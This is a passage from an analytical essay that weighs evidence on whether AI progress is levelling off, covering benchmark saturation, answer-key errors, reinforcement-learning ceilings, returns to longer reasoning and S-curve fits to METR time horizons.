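where Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They rejected a plain power law for Q because it can only bend one way, whereas scores on some tests rose faster and faster at small budgets and then more and more slowly at large ones.

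This formula has no irreducible term. Krajewski and colleagues assume that a model with unlimited computation would score 100%, so their curves flatten at the top only because scores can't go any higher. The good fit shows that an S-curve doesn't require a limit on the model's ability, but it can't prove that no such limit exists.

### Predicting scores from scale

Researchers have long been able to forecast loss better than scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in multiple-choice tests. They took five families of models, none above 13 billion parameters, and followed the steps that turn a loss into a score:

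1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. The scoring program converts this into a share of the probability given to the answers on offer.
3. The program marks the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability in step 1 rose reliably with training computation. The correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After step 2, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and step 3 weakened the correlation further.

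To forecast a task score, researchers would have to forecast the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, which lowers the loss. If the probability of a tempting wrong answer rises from 1% to 5% at the same time, the larger model gets wrong a question that the smaller one got right.

Average scores over a whole test are easier to predict than results on single questions. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their predictions missed by an average of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ's science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They present this as an answer to papers that, they say, call such predictions noisy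 and unreliable, including Lourie and colleagues (2025).

They had favourable conditions, though, because they used the same basic recipe throughout, and a factor of 6.7 is far less than the roughly 70-fold jump between early GPT generations. An average error of 2 points also matters more near the top of the scale, where a predicted score of 97% could mean a failure rate of 1% or 5%.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied what score a model can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation after other people have post-trained it in various ways. They gathered about 5,000 existing results, tested more than 2,000 further models, and estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of computation. An S-curve in the logarithm of computation fitted this boundary about as well as a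 more flexible curve did.

They then drew the boundary from the models of one period and checked it against those of the next. It held on four of six tests, which covered difficult reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, multi-step stories and broad knowledge. Newer models kept beating the old boundary on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions.

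On the four stable tests, the share of new models above the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%, a loose standard that allows anything from 0% to 4%. On one of the paper's two measures of error, the S-curve's predictions for new models were only 21% better than those of a constant that ignored computation.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that, among the earliest models in the data, size made no difference to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test. The best models with 13 billion parameters scored about 15% then, so they were near the bottom of the S-curve. Larger models showed an advantage later. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six scores to three underlying factors that explained about 95% of the variation between models, but only one factor clearly rose with computation.

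### Equal loss, unequal scores

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, although the two models had almost the same loss. If a point on that index equals a point on the ECI, a 22-point gain would raise a model's score from 10% to 92% on ARC-AGI, but only from 10% to 39% on WeirdML, where scores rise more slowly as the ECI increases.

The gain came after pretraining. Techkoll reports that Kaplan said large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a great deal but barely changed the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from OpenAI's chart that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

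The METR researchers' idea that some models use long answers better than others would explain this, since indices such as the ECI let a model write a lot before giving its final answer. One could test the idea by giving GPT-4o and o3 the same questions and the same small token limit. If the idea is right, much of o3's lead should disappear.

Pachocki argues that most other methods are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. On that view, o3 makes better use of what it gained from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this view for some tasks. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the best that post-training could achieve. On MATH and instruction following, they scored far below it, so developers could improve those scores much more without lowering the loss.

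People can therefore forecast a future model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

### Why a score stops rising

A score near the maximum may have no room left to rise. For example, Zhang and colleagues estimate that, among the latest models, the best ones with 13 billion parameters can reach 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Their formula for the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(Q / (1 − Q)), includes a term for model size, which is 0.76 × ln(size) for MATH and 0.47 × ln(size) for MMLU-Pro, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. Growing the model by a given factor therefore always adds the same amount to the log-odds on each benchmark.

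| Test | Best score at 13 billion parameters | Implied score at 130 billion | Wrong answers fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 94% | 99% | 5.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52% | 76% | 2.0 |

Larger models gain 5 points on MATH and 24 on MMLU-Pro, but the formula that gives these gains also implies that increasing model size removes a larger share of the errors on MATH. The smaller gain in points makes size appear to have stopped mattering on MATH, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the more saturated of the two tests.

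Giving the same models harder questions can show whether their scores flattened because the test was too easy. If the scores spread out again, the old test was too easy to tell the models apart. Until someone does that, the results can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Understanding AI describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks METR had at the time. That made it hard to put an upper bound on the model's ability, or to tell whether an apparent speed-up was real.

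Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the maximum score a model can reach. Krajewski and colleagues, citing Vendrow and colleagues (2025), report that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions. To allow for this, they offer a version of their formula with a ceiling below 100%.

Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A model that solves 99% of the other questions scores 94.1%, and one that solves 99.9% scores 94.9%. The second model fails a tenth as often on those questions, but on a 1,000-question test the difference between their scores is about as large as random variation.

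Coding tests have a similar weakness, because a program checks each solution and the check can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited part of the benchmark and found that many of the checks it examined rejected correct solutions. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value.

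Experts can check whether errors in the answer key explain a flat score by re-marking the questions on which the best models were marked wrong, without knowing which answer is the official one. If the models are usually right on these questions, errors in the key are the cause. When strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, the key may be wrong.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, which raises scores and can hide a real plateau. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of such exposure on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They checked whether models released after the competition did better on it than their scores on an older test would predict. The models did, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), though the study could not rule out a modest effect.

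A third possible cause is that the models' ability has stopped growing. Showing this requires testing several models, made with increasing resources, on a benchmark where the best score is well below the maximum and experts have checked the answer key. Flat scores on one old benchmark are far from enough to show it.

### A ceiling drawn through two models

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, draws an S-curve of MMLU-Pro scores against training computation that levels off near 95%. The essay bases the curve on two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25.

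To define an S-curve, you need at least its ceiling, steepness and midpoint, and two models' scores can't determine all three. Suppose one model scores 70% and another, with ten times the computation, scores 90%. S-curves with ceilings of 91%, 95% and 100% can all pass through both points. With another tenfold increase in computation, they predict scores of 91%, 94% and 97% respectively. The first curve has almost levelled off by 90%, while on the last the failure rate would still fall by more than two thirds.

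Shukla fills in the missing information with an assumption, taking an exponent of 0.34 from the 2022 scaling formula and applying it to computation. In that formula, 0.34 is the exponent for model size. When a developer divides computation sensibly between model size and data, the reducible loss falls with computation at an exponent of only about 0.15. The essay varies its exponent by 25% either way to show uncertainty, but the lowest value in that range is about 0.26, which is still too high.

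The essay's 95% ceiling is also inconsistent with its own numbers. In the essay, the score is 90% at 10^25 operations and is rising by about 12 points per tenfold increase in computation, a rate that falls by a factor of 3.6 with each further tenfold increase. Future gains therefore total 12 / ln(3.6), or about 9 points, which puts the limit at about 99%. The failure rate at a 95% limit is five times the rate at a 99% limit.

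Shukla tried several other families of curves and took their agreement at high computation as a sign of robustness. But all of them flatten by construction, so their agreement is weak evidence of a limit. One more point on MMLU-Pro does now take far more computation than it used to, but that would also happen if the models kept improving steadily, as in the example of the 20-token answer.

### Tests that models have used up

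When scores approach the maximum, researchers usually write a harder test. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a test of language understanding, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Three recent tests started with very low scores:

| Test | Best score at launch | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4: very hard mathematics problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions from many fields | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) |
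| Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives the two FrontierMath scores and reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. The launch scores on the other two tests come from Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) and Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives the latest scores on those two tests.

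The scores in each pair aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI revised Tier 4 after its launch, and Anthropic let its model use tools on Humanity's Last Exam. But these differences are unlikely to explain increases this large. The tests cover different abilities, and on each one scores rose steeply from near the bottom of the scale in less than two years.

The Remote Labor Index also shows that a few results can be misleading. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, which might have looked like a temporary limit. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored nearly twice that.

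The way tests are selected does exaggerate progress. Designers tend to keep questions that current models fail, so the first score is low and the steep part of the S-curve comes next. People also talk more about tests on which scores rise quickly than about tests on which they barely move. These three tests therefore can't show that models are improving at everything.

Test scores approach the maximum only partly because models get larger. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the best attainable score at 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge. Broad knowledge probably depends more than mathematics does on how much a model can store.

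On four tests, the best attainable score for a given amount of pretraining computation hardly moved, even though people kept finding new ways to post-train models. This is about the closest the data come to a real plateau, but more pretraining computation still raised the score. The result concerns post-training on those tests and covers mainly open-weight models, so it doesn't show that progress has halted in general.

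Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems, partly because AI can help people write new tests faster. One of Epoch's replacements for saturated tests, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of real research problems that nobody had solved. A model can't have learned the answers from its training data if no one had them, and the test can grow as long as mathematicians have open problems to add.

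### Tasks that need judgement

Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark. Developers can train models on the same kind of task with reinforcement learning, so progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on other tasks. METR's November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for more judgement.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

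A count of useful evaluations would be flat, at zero for every model, but METR also rated how close the models came. It rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on this task and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The ratings still show improvement, though a rating above the bar fits awkwardly with a count of zero, and the bar may well have been lower than what METR's staff would find useful in their own work.

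*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how, if people accept or reject a model's research ideas as a whole, several generations of models can all fall short of the standard and seem equally useless, even though each comes closer to it than the last.

Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve, and the first model's average is four standard deviations below the bar. Each new generation raises the average by one standard deviation, and reviewers look at 20 ideas from each.

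| Generation | Share of ideas above the bar | Expected number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 3 |
| 5 | 50% | 10 |

The reviewers would most likely see nothing acceptable from the first three generations and then a sudden jump, even though the models improved by the same amount each time. The early scores would be just as flat if the models weren't improving at all, so a row of zeros doesn't show whether they are improving. Reviewers have to grade the failures to find out.

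METR's two ratings are encouraging but limited. They cover one kind of task over one year and reflect the opinions of researchers at one organisation. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Models look less capable on ordinary work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original collection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

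If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap puts OpenAI's everyday work about 20 months behind the extrapolation. Naam finds that the gap is widening and that, between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A constant delay would be compatible with steady progress, but the widening gap is better evidence of slower progress on real work than any saturated benchmark. The evidence covers only a few months, however, and still shows growth.

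### What would settle the point

A convincing test for a plateau would give the same new questions to several models from one developer, each trained with more computation than the last, under the same rules about tools and length. The questions would range from easy to very hard, and experts would recheck the answer key after seeing which questions the best models missed. On open-ended tasks, graders who don't know which model wrote an answer would mark it on a scale instead of passing or failing it.

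If ability had stopped growing, newer models would score no higher than older ones at any level of difficulty, including levels with plenty of room for improvement. If the test's scale were the cause, scores would flatten on the easy questions and keep rising on the hard ones. If the answer key were faulty, there would be many disputed questions that the strongest models all answer the same way.

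Only a fairly large test can distinguish between models that score near the top of the scale. Telling a failure rate of 3% from one of 1.5% takes roughly 800 sound questions per model. On a test with 100 questions, nobody could tell whether a developer had halved the failure rate in this way.

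## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning level off

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which kept OpenAI's models improving during the years when its pretraining loss was flat, also have diminishing returns. Some reinforcement learning runs appear to approach a ceiling, and on some tests longer reasoning stops helping. It is much less clear whether the same limits would apply to a better model or training recipe.

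### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. As training went on, they measured the pass rate (the share of correct answers) on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They described the results with an S-curve in the logarithm of computation:

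R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and R(C) is the pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as training continues.
- C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets the steepness.

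The formula applies to one model with one set of training data, so A is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and its fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The table shows what these values imply if the model started at a pass rate of 30%, a round number chosen for illustration.

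| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 37.2% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 47.3% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.7% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64.3% |

Doubling the training run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 1.6 points, and doubling it again adds about half a point. Near the ceiling, each doubling shrinks the remaining gap by a factor of about 3.2, much faster than in pretraining. But the ceiling is 64.5%, so the model would still get more than a third of the answers wrong however long it trained.

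### What moves the ceiling

Changes to the training recipe shifted the fitted ceiling substantially. Ceilings from three repeats of the same run varied by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer (early recipe) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
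| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens in training, instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |

A better loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, also raised the ceiling of the early recipe. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale the rewards and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also put the selection of training problems in this group, although in one of their comparisons the ceiling rose when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

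Once the researchers had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the performance ceiling and mostly slowed the run. The effect of a single fix therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. Judging only by the run with less precise arithmetic, one would have put the limit at 52%, although rounding error caused much of the shortfall.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%, or 74% if they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, but the run was flattening near 65%.

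This is good evidence about that run, which had made 93% of its fitted gain by the halfway point. The evidence for many of the other ceilings is weaker, because the first comparisons between recipes used about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. A model trained with the final recipe's standard settings has made only about 70% of its gain by that point.

### Fitted ceilings and observed ones

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to the same runs: Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid, and a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling. They trained one copy of the open model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and some coding. Over the first 200 training steps, both curves fitted with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit).

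They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run's gains slowed, as the sigmoid predicted, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts for both runs were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics.

The worked example shows why early data can't distinguish a sigmoid from a straight line. A line drawn through the sigmoid's values at half of C_mid and at twice C_mid stays within 0.4 percentage points of the sigmoid between those points. That gap is about as large as the random error in a single measurement of 16,000 answers. At eight times C_mid, however, the sigmoid predicts a pass rate of 63.5% and the line predicts 74.6%.

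Fitting a sigmoid gives a value for the ceiling, A, even if the run hasn't begun to flatten. In that case, the value comes mostly from the assumption that the curve is a sigmoid. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess. They decided not to estimate a ceiling because most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve. They fitted a straight line instead, though that trend can't continue forever.

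If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing solutions more often, the gains should end once the model reliably does what it could already do occasionally. Some of Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After training, their models usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics.

Other results don't fit so well. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success on the first try from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. Across six benchmarks, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers can easily miss a rare strategy, so this doesn't prove that the strategies were new. Even if they weren't, making a one-in-a-thousand solution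 common can be as useful in practice as finding a new one.

The ceiling probably also depends on pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and reached higher scores for the same amount of it. They found the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. The recent drop in pretraining loss may therefore have made reinforcement learning more productive.

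### Longer reasoning, test by test

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models gain from larger token budgets. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model could summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up and could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right.

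They counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Flat by the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software problems | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
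| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | None |
| FrontierMath: hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the older models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Five of six without feedback |

On HealthBench, all six models' scores were flat within the usual 16,000 tokens, and giving them hundreds of times more made almost no difference. The models had no tools or documents, so they may have run out of useful reasoning to do. The lack of tools can't be the full explanation, because they had none on Humanity's Last Exam either and gained a lot there. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve describes their set-up, and that other tools or ways of using the tokens might do better.

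On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller reasoning budgets than later models generally did. A test run in August 2025 could have found a limit to the gains from longer reasoning that models released within the next year mostly did not share. The sample had only 12 problems, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

The team also used earlier results from cybersecurity tests. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a long simulated attack, two of the five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did so because it lacked the ability to go further, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

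These curves overstate the models' performance, because each attempt was scored by its best answer even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. That happened most on HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 when they weren't. Longer reasoning therefore helps less in critical work where nobody can check the answer straight away.

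*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that returns to inference compute diminish sharply even on METR's time horizon, which has no maximum score.

### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both work but need too much compute to drive progress for long. He starts from two charts of scores on the AIME mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a roughly similar rate, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

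By this reckoning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. To compare both with pretraining, Ord uses estimates that 100 times the training compute, about one GPT generation, improves performance as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning alone would then need a millionfold increase in compute to match one generation.

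He also thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model he takes to be its base. On the hardest MATH problems, the newer model scored 6 points higher with answers of the same length, and answers up to 30 times longer added another 28 points. Longer answers account for 82% of that gain, compared with 63% on a test of graduate-level science and 92% on a mock AIME. This matters because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

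A commenter on the forum version of *How well does RL scale* replied that reinforcement learning raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. If so, a company couldn't get the same results by giving an older model 100 times as long to reason. McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath results are consistent with this, although the newer models may also have had better pretraining. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes the extra reasoning useful, but pointed out that users still have to pay for it.

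Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. Better training recipes can also change the slope. At smaller scales, models trained with Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast as those trained with an older, widely used one.

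Another commenter found a gap in Ord's explanation for the poor slope. Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does. But a constant disadvantage shifts a curve along a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Ord accepted this and agreed that growing answer lengths might be part of the cause. If answers get longer in proportion to the number of training steps, total computation grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, though developers might avoid some of this loss by controlling answer length.

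The millionfold estimate is very uncertain because it combines a rough slope with a rough conversion between training and inference. There is much better evidence that each equal gain in score takes several times as much computation as the last.

### Whether longer reasoning is becoming unaffordable

Ord doubts that customers will pay for much more inference. Many people spend about $1 a day on AI subscriptions, and a thousandfold increase in computation per question would bring that to $1,000 a day. He expects companies to increase the computation per question only about as fast as the price of computation falls.

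However, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI adds that cheap models trained to imitate stronger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend.

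Spending per task can also rise simply because models take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates this from a rise in AI's cost relative to a human's. A model that does a job twice as long for twice the money is no less affordable than before. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, an essay on LessWrong, tests the idea with METR's data. When models completed tasks near their 50% time horizon, they cost about 3% of what a human would charge, with no upward trend across generations. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis counted only successes that cost at most 1/32 of the human price.

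Ord had suggested in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising. The essay objects that his method divides the budget needed for the longest tasks by a much shorter time horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make AI look cheaper than it is. But AI costs also stayed below human costs at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks. The data are therefore fairly strong evidence that past progress on METR's tasks didn't depend on unsustainable spending, but they don't show how much the next increase in reinforcement learning will improve performance.

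### Growth from a small base

The computation used for reinforcement learning could grow very fast at first because it started as a tiny share of all training computation. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 3.75% as much computation on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pretraining. Ord cites an xAI chart showing that the two were about equal for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

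Suppose that every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings the same gain, pretraining stays fixed, and the total training budget can grow fourfold a year.

| Reinforcement learning as a multiple of pretraining | Total training cost grows by a factor of | Time the budget needs to grow that much |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09 | 3 weeks |
| from 0.1 to 1 | 1.8 | 5 months |
| from 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 15 months |
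| from 10 to 100 | 9.2 | 19 months |

The first tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the cost, while the third requires 5.5 times the whole training budget. Progress per year slows a lot between them, even though each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning still brings the same gain. Once reinforcement learning makes up nearly all of the cost, the slowdown stops, and each further tenfold increase takes about 20 months at this rate of budget growth.

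In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used similar reasoning to forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning holds if developers don't find more efficient training methods and nothing else speeds up. Pretraining did speed up in 2026, so strong models from that year don't show that reinforcement learning avoided the slowdown.

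Using a large share of computation for reinforcement learning isn't a sign of waste, either. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, for a model with 20 million parameters. Past a certain point, further pretraining improved the model less than using the same computation for reinforcement learning.

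### What would settle the point

To show whether gains from reinforcement learning level off, developers would need to publish curves that extend at least ten times beyond the data used to fit them, since doubling a run often doesn't show which curve fits best. They would also need to make their forecasts in advance and test the models on kinds of task absent from training. If several good training recipes flattened at the same score, well below the test's maximum, that would be strong evidence of a ceiling for that model and its training data. If larger models or more varied training problems then raised the ceiling, the limit would apply only to the earlier runs.

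For longer reasoning, the most useful chart would compare successive models on the same new tasks, with budgets from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of millions. It would show the cost as a share of the price of paying a human to do the task, and the score for the final answer each model chose without outside feedback. If newer models levelled off at the same score as older ones on tasks with plenty of room for improvement, longer reasoning would be reaching its limit on those tasks. If they levelled off at higher scores for the same share of human cost, performance would still be improving without costing more relative to human work.

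## Whether progress over time is bending into an S-curve

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can each run into diminishing returns while overall progress stays steady, because developers can shift effort from one to another. The direct way to check for an overall slowdown is to plot what the best models can do against their release dates. As of late 2026, the main charts of this kind show no bend toward a ceiling, and on most of them progress has sped up since 2024. But they provide very little evidence about how high a ceiling might be.

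### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

Claims of exponential progress usually start from METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It found that the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani used METR's data to argue that progress was not exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. Their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is the main published test of an S-curve. It appears to be the Wharton forecast that Scott Alexander gives as an example of placing the bend too early.

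A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so dating the inflection also implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the time horizons of that summer's leading models as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. If the fitted curve reached its inflection near those values in June, its ceiling was between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

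For a while, mid-2025 looked like the midpoint of an S-curve. The best horizon rose by 45 minutes between o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, but by only 25 minutes between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Ge and colleagues' fitting method also gave these recent models most of the influence, because it minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. With that method, a 10% error on a 5-hour horizon counts about 5,600 times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4's 4-minute horizon, so a few months of slow growth could outweigh several years of exponential growth. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which makes a 10% error count the same for every model.

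The next models went well past the implied ceiling. The table's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies it from METR's data file. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
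| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are very wide, but for the last two models even the lower end is above 4.6 hours. The original exponential trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5, it would have reached only about 5 hours by April 2026.

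### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to judge. It treats capability as a base part multiplied by a reasoning part. The base part came from larger models, more data and simple instruction tuning, and the reasoning part came from newer kinds of post-training. Each part improves at its own rate and eventually levels off.

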